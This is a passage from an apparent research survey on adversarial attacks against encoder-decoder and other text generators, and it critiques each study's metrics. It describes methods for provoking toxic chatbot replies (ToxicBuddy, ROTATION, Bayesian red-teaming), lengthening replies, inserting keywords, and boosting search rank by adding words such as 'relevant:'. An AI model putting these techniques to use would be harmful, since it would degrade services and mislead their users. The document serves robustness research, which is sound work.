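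Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, replaced the gradients with reinforcement learning. Their generator writes whole inputs and receives a higher reward the closer a target word comes to appearing in the reply. Against an LSTM chatbot, it succeeded for 65% of common words but only 30% of malicious ones, even though the search for malicious words had twice as many iterations. Liu and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the reward depends on the chatbot's word probabilities, which many services don't reveal.

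### Making replies longer and less like the reference

Li and colleagues' white-box attack, DGSlow, changes up to five words of the latest message and leaves the earlier turns unchanged. It tries to make the reference reply less probable and the actual reply longer. To lengthen the reply, it lowers the score of the end-of-output token so that the model keeps writing.

These objectives can conflict, so DGSlow weights their gradients to find a direction that improves both. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles and the length gradient is three times as large as the other. DGSlow gives the length gradient a weight of 0.1 and the other a weight of 0.9, so a small step in the combined direction reduces both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the length loss would fall nine times as fast as the other loss.

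The attack then edits the message as follows:

1. It ranks the words by the combined gradient.
2. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, suggests 50 replacements for a highly ranked word. DGSlow removes antonyms.
3. It discards versions with new grammatical errors or a sentence similarity to the original of 0.7 or less.
4. It runs the victim on the rest and divides the length of each reply by the summed probabilities of the reference tokens. A high result means a long reply and an improbable reference.
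5. It keeps two candidates and repeats.

Li and colleagues call the last step adaptive because it can switch between keeping the best candidates and keeping random ones, depending on the iteration and the candidates' average similarity to the original. With the published settings, however, similarity makes no difference. Every candidate has a similarity above 0.7, and for any average from 0.7 to 1 the step keeps the best candidates in the first three iterations and random ones in the last two.

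They tested BART-base, T5-small and the decoder-only DialoGPT on 100 conversations from each of four datasets. These are the results for BART:

| Dataset | Reply length in tokens | BLEU | METEOR | DGSlow success | Random search success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Skill Talk | 14.9 → 23.5 | 13.9 → 8.4 | 20.5 → 19.4 | 48.0% | 30.3% |
| PersonaChat | 13.7 → 31.9 | 18.1 → 9.3 | 28.8 → 29.8 | 96.6% | 61.2% |
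| ConvAI2 | 10.6 → 23.8 | 12.2 → 6.5 | 12.0 → 10.5 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 14.7 → 34.3 | 8.0 → 4.2 | 10.9 → 9.7 | 98.4% | 52.5% |

T5 gave similar results, with success rates of 57.1%, 90.3%, 53.0% and 94.2% on the same datasets.

The success rates look high because an attack counts as successful if the average of three overlap scores falls by any amount. Almost any edit will change the reply somewhat, and a changed reply can easily score a little lower by chance. Even the random search, which picks among the candidates without regard to their effect, succeeded 30% to 61% of the time.

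The scores also penalise length. BLEU measures how much of the reply appears in the reference, so adding a sentence to a good reply lowers the score. METEOR gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the reply, and it hardly fell. On PersonaChat it rose slightly, even though DGSlow's reported success rate there is 96.6%. Many of these successes are probably adequate replies with something unnecessary added.

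One published example, from DialoGPT, fits this explanation. The user suggested talking about food and said "I love fish". After DGSlow changed "talk" to "think" and "love" to "like", the chatbot still said that it liked fish, asked about the user's favourite kind and listed other foods. It added that it talked a lot on IRC, a chat network mentioned in its assigned persona. That remark is odd, but the reply still answers the message.

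Longer output seems to account for most of DGSlow's success. NMTSloth, an older attack designed only to lengthen the output, came within 1 to 12 percentage points of DGSlow's success rate on BART. Doubling the length of a reply uses more of the operator's computing time, so the attack has some practical importance even when the reply remains sensible. But Li and colleagues used no human raters, so their results don't show how often the replies became irrelevant, and the attack is not designed to make them harmful.

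Their transfer results have the same weakness. On Empathetic Dialogues, edits found on T5 succeeded on BART 63.9% of the time, not far above the 52.5% for random search on BART itself.

### Harmless-looking questions that draw toxic replies

Researchers usually measure harm directly by scoring the reply with a classifier. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent a million posts from each of several online forums to two encoder-decoder chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. They measured toxicity with Google's Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

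BlenderBot-small gave toxic replies to about 11% of the toxic posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan and about 7% of the non-toxic ones. Non-toxic posts still drew more toxic replies in total because there were far more of them. Exchanges with a non-toxic post and a toxic reply made up 5.21% of the total, compared with 3.17% for those in which both were toxic.

Si and colleagues then trained the language model GPT-2 on the non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies, to write new messages of the same kind. This attack, which they call ToxicBuddy, writes complete questions rather than editing a user's message. It drew toxic replies to non-toxic questions in 23.47% of exchanges with TwitterBot, the source of its training examples. The same approach failed on BlenderBot-small, where the rate was 2.70%, lower than with the original posts.

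The questions trained on TwitterBot also worked on chatbots the attack had never queried. The first two models in the table are encoder-decoders. "Selected" means Si and colleagues trained ToxicBuddy only on the groups of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies.

| Chatbot | Ordinary conversation | ToxicBuddy | ToxicBuddy, selected | Selected, by a second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-medium | 0.71% | 3.27% | 4.03% | 3.67% |
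| BlenderBot-large | 0.71% | 6.67% | 10.57% | 9.43% |
| DialoGPT | 0.00% | 8.27% | 10.43% | 3.63% |

BlenderBot-large and DialoGPT are about equally vulnerable by Perspective's scores, but the second classifier, which is trained on dialogue, flags more than twice as many replies from BlenderBot-large as from DialoGPT. Neither classifier is very accurate. Three of the researchers labelled 950 sentences by hand and decided by majority vote which were toxic. Only 53% of the sentences Perspective flagged were toxic, and it found 64% of the toxic ones. Of the sentences the second classifier flagged, 78% were toxic, but it found only 27% of the toxic ones. Small differences between chatbots on these measures are therefore weak evidence that one is more vulnerable than another.

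Non-toxic questions are also not necessarily neutral. Many of the questions concern race, religion or politicians, and some presuppose hostility, for example by asking why someone hates a group. A classifier can give such a question a low toxicity score because it contains no abusive words. The question can still provoke a toxic reply, so a tester should count it separately from an ordinary question.

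### An editor trained to provoke malevolence

*Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that edits real messages within their original conversations to try to provoke offensive replies. The editing model, ROTATION, reads the conversation and chooses whether to keep, replace, delete or insert a token at each position of the latest message. It then reads the edited message and can revise it further. During reinforcement learning, ROTATION receives a reward when a classifier labels the chatbot's reply malevolent.

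The reward applies to a whole edited message and doesn't show how much each edit contributed, so a second network learns to estimate a reward for each edit operation. Because querying the chatbot is slow, Ren and colleagues first train both networks offline. They make random edits to messages from a labelled collection, then use the reverse sequence of edits as an example of how to get back to the real message. The networks then continue learning by attacking DialoGPT.

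Three constraints are meant to keep the edit small and innocent. Let $J_r$ be the expected reward, and let $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$ be the similarity to the original message, the average negative log-probability per token (lower is more fluent) and the rise in the message's own malevolence score. Training solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\theta}\; J_r - \lambda_1(\alpha_1 - J_1) - \lambda_2(J_2 - \alpha_2) - \lambda_3(J_3 - \alpha_3)$$

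where $\theta$ stands for the editor's parameters and the limits are $\alpha_1 = 1.0$, $\alpha_2 = 5.834$ and $\alpha_3 = 0$. Each weight $\lambda$ rises while the editor breaks the corresponding limit, which makes further violations more costly. These are penalties, however, so nothing stops the finished editor from breaking a limit.

Ren and colleagues report a distinct attack success rate, which counts duplicate successful messages once but still divides by all attempts. In their tests, a retrained ToxicBuddy succeeded in 42.52% of attempts, but its distinct rate was 12.53%. ROTATION reached a distinct rate of 28.43%, compared with 9.18% for unedited messages. On a second set of conversations, from Twitter, the distinct rates were 17.70% for ROTATION and 8.58% for unedited messages.

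The editor did not keep within its limits, though. The average similarity was 0.79, and the edited messages' malevolence score rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the fluency limit held. Other versions of the editor suggest how much this matters:

| Version | Distinct success | Similarity | Rise in malevolence of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited messages | 9.18% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trained on equal numbers of malevolent and harmless examples | 9.98% | 0.81 | 0.06 |
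| Offline training only | 12.20% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Main version | 28.43% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Main version, 18 attempts | 93.87% | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The version that came closest to adding no malevolence did hardly better than no attack. The version without offline training was an exception to the pattern. It raised the malevolence score by 0.19 but succeeded only 5.55% of the time, probably because its text was much less fluent. Still, much of ROTATION's success seems to come from making the user's message ruder. In Ren and colleagues' example, the original message already contains an insult, and the edit replaces it with a different insulting word, which the chatbot repeats in its reply. The earlier turns of that conversation were abusive too.

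Repeated attempts also raise the 93.87% figure. The attack edits each failed message again, up to 18 times, and stops at the first success. A baseline that replaces random words with offensive ones reached 48.79% under the same conditions.

Human raters confirmed part of the result. In a sample of 500, the distinct success rate was 35.6%, but the raters judged only 63.4% of the edited messages consistent with the originals. If the same percentage held among the successes, about 23% of attempts both succeeded and kept the meaning.

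Ren and colleagues also tried the editor on two larger chatbots from 2023, without training it on them. On Alpaca, its distinct success rate was 14.58%, while unedited messages drew malevolent replies 10.35% of the time. On Vicuna, the rates were 14.40% and 12.96%. The gain on Vicuna is only 1.4 percentage points and could be due to chance.

### Small edits against an encoder-decoder chatbot

DialoGPT, Alpaca and Vicuna are all decoder-only, so none of ROTATION's success rates apply to BART or BlenderBot. But someone could train the same editor against an encoder-decoder model, because the method needs only the text of the reply and a classifier.

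There is evidence that editing a message can make an encoder-decoder chatbot reply offensively. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, attacked BlenderBot-3B by replacing a few words in messages from a large pool. Their search fits two statistical models to the results of earlier queries. One predicts which message is worth editing, and the other predicts which replacement words will produce the most offensive reply. The search also favours inputs that differ from those it has already found, so that it doesn't keep repeating the same attack.

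In the most relevant test, Lee and colleagues removed every input that a classifier considered offensive, including edited ones. They allowed 20,000 queries for each pool of messages:

| Method | Questions written by a language model | Small talk between people |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages, unedited | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Search for the best messages, unedited | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Search and edit | 15.6% | 21.2% |

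Editing well-chosen messages more than doubled the success rate for the generated questions and raised it sixfold for small talk, as the last two rows show. When Lee and colleagues allowed offensive inputs, the rates were 41.2% and 45.0%, so more than half of that success depended on offensive inputs, much as ROTATION's success seems to depend on ruder messages.

Lee and colleagues did not require an edited message to resemble the original, so these are still not meaning-preserving attacks. The classifier also scored each reply together with its input, so an input just below the limit could have helped a mild reply count as offensive. A stricter test would score the reply alone, allow only edits that keep the meaning, and include the earlier turns of the conversation.

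## Comparing how exposed different generation tasks are

Success rates from separate studies can't show whether translators, summarisers or chatbots are most vulnerable to small input edits, because the studies differ in their models, edit sizes and definitions of success as well as in the task. The few studies that ran the same attack on several tasks are more useful, but even they don't produce a ranking.

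### The same attack on BART in three tasks

In *Precisely the Point*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BART for three tasks and attacked 2,000 examples of each. They used XSum for summarisation and WIKIPERSON for table-to-text generation, where the model turns a list of facts about a person into a short biography. For dialogue they used Dialogue NLI, where the model continues a conversation and should stay consistent with a few facts about the speaker.

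The search deletes each input word in turn and measures how much BART's score on the reference output drops. Starting with the most influential word, it tries replacing each word with its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space and keeps the first replacement that lowers the output's BLEU. It stops once BLEU reaches zero or the edit distance from the original input, probably counted in characters, exceeds 30.

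| Task | Measure | Before | After | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | −8.75% |
| | FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | −15.53% |
| | QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | −5.20% |
| Table-to-text | PARENT F1 | 71.56 | 67.19 | −6.11% |
| Dialogue | Perplexity of the reference reply | 10.30 | 12.01 | +16.48% |
| | Perplexity of consistent replies | 22.08 | 22.75 | +2.95% |
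| | Hit@1 | 37.64 | 35.62 | −5.67% |

FactCC and QuestEval estimate whether the source supports the summary, and PARENT compares the generated text with both the input table and a reference. The paper's text reports 5.67% for both QuestEval and the perplexity of consistent replies, but its results table lists that figure only for Hit@1.

The order of tasks in the last column, with dialogue at the top, mostly reflects the choice of measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per token, so it grows faster than the loss. The 16.48% rise in dialogue perplexity is a rise of only about 6.6% in log-loss, close to the table-to-text figure. FactCC fell by a much larger percentage than PARENT F1 because it started so low, but it fell by fewer points (2.6 compared with 4.4).

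The edits also differed in size relative to the input. A distance of 30 is 18% of the length of one WIKIPERSON input, which has about 166 characters, but 1.5% of the length of a 2,000-character news article.

Hit@1 has a more basic problem, which is that BART scored below chance on it before any attack. Each conversation comes with ten candidate replies that fit the earlier text and ten that contradict it, and Hit@1 is the share of cases in which BART gives the highest probability to one that fits. Random choice would score 50%, but BART scored under 38%. Because it already tended to prefer contradictions, a further drop of two points is weak evidence of how exposed it is to edits.

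Some of the table-to-text edits changed the facts. In one input, the search turned "Adam Darski" into "Damien Darski", June into April, and the band Behemoth into "Dream". BART correctly copied all three changes into the biography, but the text then matched the reference less well. BART also invented details about when the band was formed, but it had done that for the unedited table too.

Other examples contain new errors. After small changes to a report on an internet court in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, BART placed the court in South Korea, although the edited text still mentioned legal agents in Hangzhou and Beijing. The search only tries to lower BLEU, and nobody chose South Korea as a target, so the test shows that small edits can degrade BART's output in all three tasks but not that an attacker could steer it. Wu and colleagues also didn't test random swaps of the same size, which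 might have done much of the same damage. They used the results to motivate AdvSeq, a training method meant to make BART more robust.

### Steering a summariser and a translator

We know of no study that runs a targeted attack on one model across several tasks. The closest is Seq2Sick, which Cheng and colleagues used to insert keywords into both summaries and translations, though they attacked two separate models of similar design. With three keywords, the attack succeeded on 69.6% of translations and 43.0% of Gigaword summaries, but it also changed a larger share of the input words for translations (46%, compared with 29%).

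Whether translation or summarisation looks easier to attack depends on how one measures the edit. However many keywords the attack had to insert, it changed fewer words for the translator than for the summariser, but those words made up a larger share of the translator's shorter inputs. A reader who is suspicious of any odd word would be more likely to catch the attack on the summariser, while one who judges by the proportion of odd words would be more likely to catch the attack on the translator.

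The attack that must change the word at every output position shows a similar pattern. It succeeded at about the same rate on both tasks but changed 7% of the input words for summarization and 30% for translation. The BLEU score between the edited and original inputs was 0.83 for summarization and 0.35 for translation.

A mismatch between training and test data may also have affected the result. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested the summariser on Gigaword, but they trained the translator on parliamentary debates, web pages and news commentary and tested it on image captions. Even without an attack, the translator turned "A child is splashing in the water" into "Ein Kind im Wasser" ("a child in the water"). A translator may be easier to attack when its input is unlike its training data.

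The outputs also differ in length. A typical headline from the study, "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages", has eight words, so three keywords would take up more than a third of it. A translation of an 11.5-word caption has more room for them. This difference in length alone could explain much of the gap in success with three keywords.

The success rates also include invalid attacks. The later audit of Seq2Sick counted these only for translation, and the share for summaries could be higher or lower.

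In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made speech translation systems produce sentences of their choice by subtly changing a recording or using specially generated music. This result may not carry over to text input because audio, unlike text, can be changed in tiny steps.

### Hiding mistakes from a grammar corrector

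A grammar corrector rewrites a sentence to correct its mistakes. Raina, Lu and Gales (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, point out that such systems can assess a learner's grammar without an examiner. If the score depends on how many corrections the system makes, a dishonest candidate wants it to copy the sentence unchanged.

In *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, Raina and Gales (2022) looked for word swaps that a candidate could memorise and use in any essay, since the candidate can't query the system during an exam. They searched for the replacements that most reduced the number of corrections that Gramformer, a public transformer-based corrector, made to a set of learner essays. They then tried a dictionary of about 15 swaps on two other test sets, BEA and CoNLL.

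In sentences that contained a word from the dictionary, the average number of corrections fell by about 5%, from 2.67 to 2.51 on BEA and from 2.55 to 2.44 on CoNLL. The candidate wants zero corrections, so this is a very weak attack. Any human marker would also notice swaps such as "metamorphosis" for "life" and "panama" for "time". Some swaps that helped on the training essays failed on new ones. For example, replacing "other" with "extraterrestrial" raised the average from 2.1 to 2.3.

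Even the small drop may not mean that the corrector missed anything. A corrector should remove "the" from a sentence such as "I go to the school every day". If the candidate replaces "school" with "trifecta", another swap from the study, the sentence makes no sense but "the" is no longer wrong, so the corrector should make fewer corrections. Testing this would require a person to count the grammatical mistakes in each edited sentence.

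Raina and Gales also swapped pronouns and found what they call a worrying gender bias. Changing male pronouns to female ones reduced corrections by 7.2% on the learner essays, but the swap affected only 40 sentences, and the drop amounts to six corrections. Changing female pronouns to male ones increased corrections by 64.3%. However, the rule always replaces "her" with "his", so "I met her" becomes "I met his", which contains a new mistake. Much of the increase could come from Gramformer fixing such mistakes.

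White-box attacks on grammar correctors seem stronger. *Beyond Hard Samples* (2023) notes that earlier research found sequence-to-sequence correctors "quite vulnerable" to such attacks. Someone with a copy of the corrector could use one to prepare an essay in advance, though a candidate could not run the attack during an exam.

Translation models have to ignore many of the mistakes that grammar correction models have to catch, and they are fairly good at it. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) put one wrong article, preposition or noun ending into each sentence and tested four translation models. The errors lowered COMET, a learned quality measure, by about one point out of 100. The encoder's vectors for the wrong word and the correct one generally moved closer together from layer to layer, which suggests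 that the encoder partly repairs the mistake.

These mistakes were random, and an attacker would look for worse ones. The repair also depends on an obvious correct form. An encoder can treat "a apple" as "an apple", but if an attacker replaces "helps" with "harms", the sentence contains no mistake to repair.

### Three tasks with computer code

In *CodeAttack*, Jha and Reddy (2022) tested CodeT5, a version of T5 for programming languages, on translating C# into Java, fixing bugs in Java functions and summarising PHP code in English. Their attack masks each token to find the ones that most affect the output scores. It then replaces those with suggestions from another code model, allowing only tokens of the same type, so a variable name can only replace another variable name. They call this a black-box attack, although it needs the model's logits.

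| Task | Score before and after | Points lost | Share lost | Success | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 74.0 → 61.7 | 12.3 | 17% | 89.3% | 2.6 |
| Repair | 61.1 → 53.2 | 7.9 | 13% | 99.4% | 2.1 |
| Summarisation | 20.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 | 45% | 82.8% | 10.1 |

Which task appears most exposed depends on the measure. Translation lost the most points, summarisation lost the largest share of its score, and repair had the highest attack success rate. Jha and Reddy conclude that translation is the easiest to attack, but this is true only in points. They also used different metrics, scoring the English summaries with BLEU and the other two tasks with CodeBLEU, which also considers program structure. The small drop for repair is poor evidence of robustness because a repaired function is nearly identical to the buggy one, so even a model that fixed nothing could score well.

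The edits also broke some of the programs. Three people checked a sample and judged the syntax correct in 70% of the edited C# programs, 60% of the Java ones and 76% of the Python ones. In one example, the attack changed the type "byte" to "bytes", which is not a built-in type in C#. A model that translates the code faithfully might reproduce the mistake and score lower because of it.

### Pushing a page up the search results

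T5 can also rank documents. The model monoT5 reads a search query and a document in a fixed template that ends with "Relevant:", and the search engine sorts documents by the probability that the next word is "true". This is an unusual case of text generation because the model generates only one word, but website owners have an obvious motive to attack it.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, added words from the template to documents without looking at any particular query. One example is a page that sells flea remedies and contains almost nothing about how long fleas live. Adding "true true" raised its predicted relevance probability for that question from 0.11 to 0.46.

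They then tested single documents among the top 1,000 results for queries from a standard search benchmark. With the base-size model, adding "relevant:" five times to the start of a document moved it up by an average of 64 places on the 2019 queries and 51 on the 2020 queries. The document's rank improved about three-quarters of the time. This is a valid attack because the added words don't make the document more relevant.

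But the attack doesn't seem to work by giving the model its answer in advance. With the base-size model, "relevant: false" raised documents more than "relevant: true" did. On the smallest model, "information:", which isn't in the template, worked far better than "relevant:" and raised documents by more than 100 places. Larger models were also vulnerable, but to different words. The version with 3 billion parameters was hardly affected by "relevant:", yet five copies of "important" inserted at random positions raised documents by 42 to 50 places.

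These figures are for the best of several positions and repetition counts, so an attacker who had to guess these settings would do worse. Documents already near the top also moved less, and a page that rises from 600th to 540th place gets no more visitors.

A ranking attack can succeed where keyword insertion would fail, because a small rise in a page's score can be enough to move it above the next page. An inserted keyword has to score higher than every other word at some position in the output.

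### The evidence for each task

The table lists the result we find most informative for each task, including some from earlier sections. The attacks' goals differ, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Size of edit | Strongest evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Remove the translation of a word that stays in the source | 12% of tokens | TWGA succeeded in 73% of cases on news | Readers rated only 34% of a sample of edited sentences meaningful |
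| Summarisation | Make the summary omit the lead sentence | Synonyms for important words in the opening sentences | Share of BART summaries with the lead sentence fell from 87% to 36% | Unclear test for whether a sentence is present |
| Dialogue | Draw an offensive reply to a message that passes a filter | A few words | 21% success against BlenderBot-3B, compared with 3% for the best unedited messages | Edited messages did not have to keep their meaning |
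| Table-to-text | Worsen the text | Edit distance of about 30 | PARENT F1 fell by 6% in the test by Wu and colleagues | Some edits changed the facts |
| Grammar correction | Hide mistakes | Memorised swaps for about 15 words | Raina and Gales reduced corrections by about 5% | Swaps may remove real mistakes |
| Code translation | Worsen the code | 2.6 tokens | CodeT5 lost 12 points in the test by Jha and Reddy | Edits often broke the program |
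| Search ranking | Raise a document's rank | One word, five times | Parry and colleagues raised documents by 51 to 64 places | Best setting chosen afterwards; little effect near the top |

The best evidence that an attacker can control a particular word comes from translation. The evidence for summarisation is nearly as worrying in practice, because omissions are hard to notice. Attacks on grammar correction have the weakest results, but Raina and Gales also set the hardest conditions, since their attacker could not query the system during the exam and needed swaps simple enough to memorise.

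### What might make a task more exposed

Input length is the easiest explanation to check, because Cheng and colleagues attacked the same kind of summariser on inputs of different lengths. Inputs averaged 35.5 words in DUC2003 and 30.1 in Gigaword. With one keyword, the attack changed 2.25 words on DUC2003 and 2.04 on Gigaword, or 6% and 7% of the input. With three, it changed 9.35 and 8.86 words, or 26% and 29%. The attack therefore changed slightly more words in the longer inputs but a smaller share of them, and it succeeded slightly less often. This is consistent with each edit having less effect in a longer text, but the difference in length is small and the summariser was trained only on Gigaword.

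Input length can't fully explain the differences between tasks. In the BART test, the edits made up a much larger share of a typical table than of a news article, yet ROUGE-L for summaries fell by a larger percentage than PARENT F1 for biographies. The tasks also differ in how much of the input matters, since a biography should include nearly every fact in a short table, while a news summary depends on only a few sentences of the article.

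Copying may protect against steering while making scores look worse. When BART copies the name "Damien" from an edited table, it loses points for a correct output. An attacker gains little from this, since the false name is already visible in the input. For tasks with a lot of copying, a tester should count only output errors that don't appear in the edited input.

The evidence is mixed on whether a task is also safer when the input leaves little choice about the output. For example, there is usually only one right way to translate a number, but there are many good replies to "I love fish". In the CodeT5 results, repair lost the smallest share of its score and summarisation the largest, which fits this idea, but the success rates don't. Translation is also a counterexample, because TWGA could often remove a word from the output even though the source still called for it.

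Freedom of wording mainly affects how easily we can recognise a failure, because overlap scores can't distinguish a harmful omission from a harmless rewording. We suspect this makes attacks on loosely constrained tasks harder to detect, but there is no good evidence that it makes them easier to carry out.

T5 would be a good model for testing these explanations because the same weights can translate and summarise. A tester could give it the same news articles with each task prefix, try to make the same keyword appear in the output in English or German, and allow the same number of changed words. If the tester also barred the keyword and its equivalents from the edited source, any remaining difference in success would be much better evidence about the tasks than any comparison so far.

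### Whether large language models are sturdier

The best recent comparison is for code translation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *SoK*, a survey of security in AI coding tools with new experiments. They compared the results with published ones for four smaller models, including CodeT5 and PLBART, which are both encoder-decoders for code.

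One benchmark, CoTR, rewrites Java and Python programs without changing what they do, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. It then runs the translated program on tests, which avoids the problems of overlap scores. The language models consistently lost less accuracy than the smaller models, though Qwen3's loss was unusually large. When translating from Python to Java, it passed the tests for 56% of unedited programs but lost 38% of those successes after the rewriting. This was mostly because it did not follow the format the tests required, and adding a few examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

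The other benchmark, CodeRobustness, gave a mixed result for translation between Java and C#. The next table shows how much of the BLEU score each group lost:

| Change to the program | Language models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the code in breadth-first order | 46–72% | 83% |
| Rebuild the code in depth-first order | 34–72% | 85% |
| Delete part of the syntax tree | 26–51% | 56% |

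The smaller models did better when the benchmark changed a function's signature, though metrics designed for code showed a smaller gap than BLEU. Deleting part of a program also removes part of what the translation should contain, so some of the loss in the last row is justified.

*SoK* concludes that language models are more robust, but its comparison has two limits. The figures for the smaller models come from earlier papers, while the language models translated a sample of 200 programs from each benchmark. The edits also came from fixed collections, not from a search for the changes that would most harm GPT-4o or Gemini, so a model that does well on these edits could still fail against an attacker who adapts to that model.

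Judging by a related experiment in the same survey, size alone doesn't make a model robust. The task was to detect security flaws in code, which is classification rather than generation. Under attack, the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small fine-tuned model, changed by an average of 6%, compared with 4% for GPT-4o and 19% for Gemini and Llama 4.

For text, the advantage of language models also depends on the type of edit. In the 2024 tests on news summaries, chatbots handled typing errors far better than BART did, but they were not much better with moved sentences. In the 2026 translation tests with ATO, language models lost only slightly less quality than the encoder-decoder NLLB-200.

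None of these comparisons shows that removing the separate encoder makes a model more robust. The decoder-only models were usually far larger and trained on much more text, and either difference could explain the result. A fairer test would compare attacks on encoder-decoder and decoder-only models of the same size and with the same training data, like the pairs that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained in 2025.

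## Making a generator harder to steer

Someone who has to keep an encoder-decoder can still make it harder to steer by retraining it on altered inputs, cleaning text before it reaches the model, or checking the output.

### Training on the worst small change

Adversarial training looks for the model weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss when someone has made the most harmful small change $\delta$ to each input:

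$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)\Big]$$

The change applies to the embeddings, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so training programs approximate it by taking one or a few steps up the gradient.

Researchers developed many adversarial training methods for classifiers, and these methods have done little to improve BART's summaries of unedited articles. Wu and colleagues, who attacked BART in three tasks, also fine-tuned it on XSum with two of the methods, FreeLB and FreeAT. ROUGE-L was 36.89 with FreeLB and 37.16 with FreeAT, compared with 36.88 for ordinary fine-tuning. Because the articles were unedited, these scores don't show whether the training protects BART against attacks.

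The loss is probably part of the problem. Suppose BART gives "helps" a probability of 0.6, "aids" 0.3 and "arrests" 0.1, and a change to the input swaps the last two. If the reference says "helps", the log-loss stays at 0.51, so training does nothing about the change. A loss that compares the full distributions $p$ and $q$ would register it:

$$\mathrm{KL}_S(p,q) = \sum_w (p_w - q_w)\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

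This symmetric KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and 0.44 in the example.

### AdvSeq step by step

AdvSeq, the training method Wu and colleagues propose, builds on this loss:

1. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the input and of the decoder's earlier tokens. The loss is the ordinary log-loss plus the divergence between the clean and noisy outputs.
2. A part called AdvGrad moves both sets of embeddings one step up the gradient of that loss and limits the total change to a length of 0.2.
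3. A part called AdvSwap replaces real tokens. For summaries, it picks the 15% with the largest gradients. For tables, it picks tokens that also appear in sampled parts of the reference. The replacement is the token whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. The model learns to give both altered versions the same output probabilities as the original, again using the divergence. One update combines this with the gradient from the first step.

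Training takes about four times as long per batch as ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 times the memory.

The published settings, taken literally, make the second step mostly random. Noise of up to 0.01 in each of a token's 1,024 coordinates has a total length of about 4 over a 500-token article, while the gradient step adds only 0.4 before the method scales both down. The actual program may scale the noise differently.

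The swaps are also rather crude. In one article, "struck by a girl" became "strike girls", and "in an inappropriate way" became "InAn Way", which loses the important word "inappropriate". Training on such text may help with garbled inputs, but is less likely to help with a fluent swap such as "party" for "government".

On unedited inputs, AdvSeq improved most scores slightly:

| Dataset | Measure | BART | AdvSeq |
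|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | ROUGE-L | 36.88 | 37.69 |
| | FactCC | 23.64 | 24.67 |
| | QuestEval | 45.89 | 47.61 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 40.79 | 41.79 |
| | FactCC | 76.09 | 72.43 |
| | QuestEval | 51.15 | 51.50 |
| WIKIPERSON | BLEU | 31.30 | 30.37 |
| | PARENT | 56.40 | 57.33 |
| Dialogue NLI | Perplexity of the reference (lower is better) | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| | Hit@1 | 36.5 | 38.7 |

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed, since AdvSeq's FactCC score fell by almost four points on CNN/DailyMail. Two annotators compared 100 AdvSeq outputs per dataset with BART's. On WIKIPERSON, they judged AdvSeq's more faithful in 40% of cases and less faithful in 19%. On XSum, the figures were 27% and 19.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

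When Wu and colleagues removed the divergence from AdvGrad, all five of its XSum scores became identical to FreeLB's, including the ROUGE-L of 36.89. Removing the change to the decoder's tokens lowered ROUGE-L by 0.34, and removing the change to the input lowered it by 0.11. Most of the gain therefore depends on the divergence, and the change to the input, which most resembles an input attack, contributes least. These ablations used unedited articles, so they don't show which part helps against an attack.

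Wu and colleagues report that AdvSeq's scores fell least under attack on almost every measure. But in their published examples, BART and AdvSeq receive the same edited input. If the search for edits ran only against BART, some of AdvSeq's advantage may come from having different weights.

In the example about the Hangzhou internet court, AdvSeq correctly placed the court in China, while BART placed it in South Korea. But when the attack altered a table about the French entomologist Achille Raffray, both models wrote that he was born in Rio de Janeiro, which the table doesn't mention.

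In *FRSUM*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) train summarisers to prefer the correct name or number to others in the same article. During training, they also perturb the encoder's output in the direction that makes the correct one less probable. BART gave a wrong candidate a higher probability than the correct one at some step for 26.7% of the names and numbers in XSum references before this training, and for 24.3% afterwards. Human annotators found that T5's factual errors on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles fell from 30 to 17.5 on average. The method reduces ordinary mistakes, but the tests didn't include edited inputs.

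### Training on an attack's own edits

A simpler method adds edited sentences to the training data and keeps their original translations. This makes sense only if the edits preserve the meaning. In an example from Michel and colleagues, an unrestricted attack replaces "Pourquoi" (why) with "construisant" (building). Training on that sentence with the translation "Why do this?" would teach the model to mistranslate.

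They compared training on such edits with training on misspellings. The table gives their French-to-English results. "Half" means the clean and edited sentences had equal weight in the loss, and "all" means the model saw only edited sentences.

| Training | chrF on unedited text | Relative fall in chrF under the misspelling attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.6% |
| Misspellings, half | 55.88 | 16.1% |
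| Misspellings, all | 55.60 | 15.7% |
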